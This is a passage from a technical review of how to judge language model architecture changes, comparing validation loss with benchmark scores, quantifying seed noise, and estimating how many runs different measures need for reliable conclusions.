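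### Whether the mismatch is confined to attention

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mismatch occurs mostly in designs that change the output of attention. They base this mainly on sigmoid attention and SSMax, so the same doubts apply. They also cite Tay and colleagues (2023), who found smaller mismatches across ten architecture families, which suggests the problem is not limited to attention.

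Gao and colleagues found a mismatch between validation loss and benchmark scores without changing the architecture. They put each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then trained on ordinary text. The model had the same average benchmark score, 56.7 per cent, as a standard model trained on 50 per cent more tokens, but its validation loss was about 0.03 nats higher. This is compatible with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result, because adding the addresses changes the training text.

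Allen-Zhu (2025) raises a more serious challenge in *Physics of Language Models*, arguing that average loss hides differences between skills. Suppose that one token in a hundred can be predicted only by finding a name earlier in the text. A design that is 2 nats worse on those tokens and 0.02 nats better on all the others would have almost the same loss as the baseline but be much worse at retrieving information from earlier in the text.

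Allen-Zhu compared transformers with Mamba-2 and two kinds of linear attention, three designs that compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. In one test, the model had to recall one of five birth years scattered through a Wikipedia passage. Transformers did better even when the passage was no longer than 500 tokens, well within the 4,096-token sequences used in training. For each benchmark, Allen-Zhu kept the best score from two learning rates for the transformers and three for the other designs, so selection slightly favoured the other designs.

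These models were matched on amount of training rather than on loss, so the results don't directly contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues. But the nine benchmarks behind the shared curve mostly consist of short questions about common sense and general knowledge, and none tests whether a model can find a fact in a long passage. Llama and Mamba could score the same on those benchmarks and still differ at retrieval. A change to attention is especially likely to cause such a difference, because attention is how a transformer looks up earlier tokens.

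### Seed noise in benchmark scores

Judging designs by benchmarks would avoid these problems, but benchmark scores vary a great deal between seeds. Allen-Zhu trained a Llama-style model with 1.3 billion parameters eight times, each time on 100 billion tokens with a different seed. The table gives the approximate range of scores across seeds. The estimates in the last column assume that scores are normally distributed, in which case the range of eight results averages 2.85 standard deviations.

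| Benchmark | Range over seeds (points) | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | 9 | 3.2 |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 8 | 2.8 |
| Other benchmarks with written answers | 3–5 | 1.1–1.8 |
| LAMBADA | up to 4 | 1.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3 | 1.1 |
| Other standard benchmarks | 1–3 | 0.4–1.1 |

A second version of the experiment kept the data order fixed and varied only the initial weights. The scores still varied substantially, though HellaSwag scores and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable in both versions.

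Allen-Zhu advises readers to trust only differences larger than these ranges. This rule is close to the usual 5 per cent significance test for comparing two single runs, which requires a gap of 2.77 standard deviations. A 2-point gain on LAMBADA from one run of each design is therefore no evidence of an improvement.

Gao and colleagues report much less variation. Over three runs, their ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. However, all three runs started from the same checkpoint, taken after 144 billion tokens, or 90 per cent of training, and differed only in the text used for the last 10 per cent. By then the learning rate had fallen to about 12 per cent of its peak, so the weights had little chance to move apart. The figure therefore probably understates the variation between independent runs.

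Averaging across benchmarks also reduces the noise, because higher scores on some tend to cancel lower scores on others. Even in these closely related runs, the standard deviation on a single benchmark was as high as 0.9 points. In the three-seed experiments by Zhao and colleagues, whose runs were separate from the start, the standard deviation of a twelve-benchmark average was 0.13 to 0.21 points. That is somewhat more than 0.1, though three runs are too few to be sure of the difference.

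Gaps on individual benchmarks also cancelled out when Zhao and colleagues trained a baseline on two kinds of hardware. The two runs' averages differed by only 0.01 points, but one run was 2.9 points better on BoolQ and the other was 2.1 points better on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If the gaps on different benchmarks were independent, the averages would typically differ by about 0.35 points. The near-perfect match was therefore partly luck and is weaker evidence than it seems that the hardware made no difference.

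### Which measure suits which claim

For small gains from a change of architecture, loss is the more sensitive measure. In Gao and colleagues' baseline run, the average score rose by 7 points between 16 and 160 billion tokens, while the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a fall in loss of about 0.22 nats. A gain of 0.01 nats would then be worth about 0.3 points. With a seed noise of 0.003 nats in the loss and 0.2 points in the average score, the formula for 80 per cent power gives these numbers of runs:

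| Measure | Seed noise | Expected gain | Runs of each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.003 nats | 0.01 nats | 2 |
| Average of ten or twelve benchmarks | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 7 |
| One benchmark | 1 point | 0.3 points | about 175 |

Loss is therefore the right measure for a claim that a layer makes training more efficient, provided both designs train on the same text. A benchmark average is still useful because it can reveal a failure like sigmoid attention's, even in a single run. A drop in that average is a reason to check the evaluation code as well as the design.

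A claim that a model has become more capable needs benchmark results, averaged over many tasks and several seeds. When a model's accuracy is still close to chance, its loss on the correct answers can be more informative. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curve fitted Mamba on ARC-Challenge even though the model's accuracy never rose above chance. Changes to the training text should also be tested on benchmarks, because the relation between loss and ability may change with the text.

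Changes to attention should be tested directly on retrieval, at the input lengths people will use. Allen-Zhu recommends also training small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links. On these tasks, Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens, let transformers follow chains two to four times as long. Adding the layers to a standard 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on ordinary text made no clear difference. Allen-Zhu reports that the advantage became clear in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, which suggests that the effect seen on the artificial tasks was real. But Allen-Zhu designed both the layers and the tasks, so a stronger test would be whether results on the tasks also predict which of other people's designs succeed.
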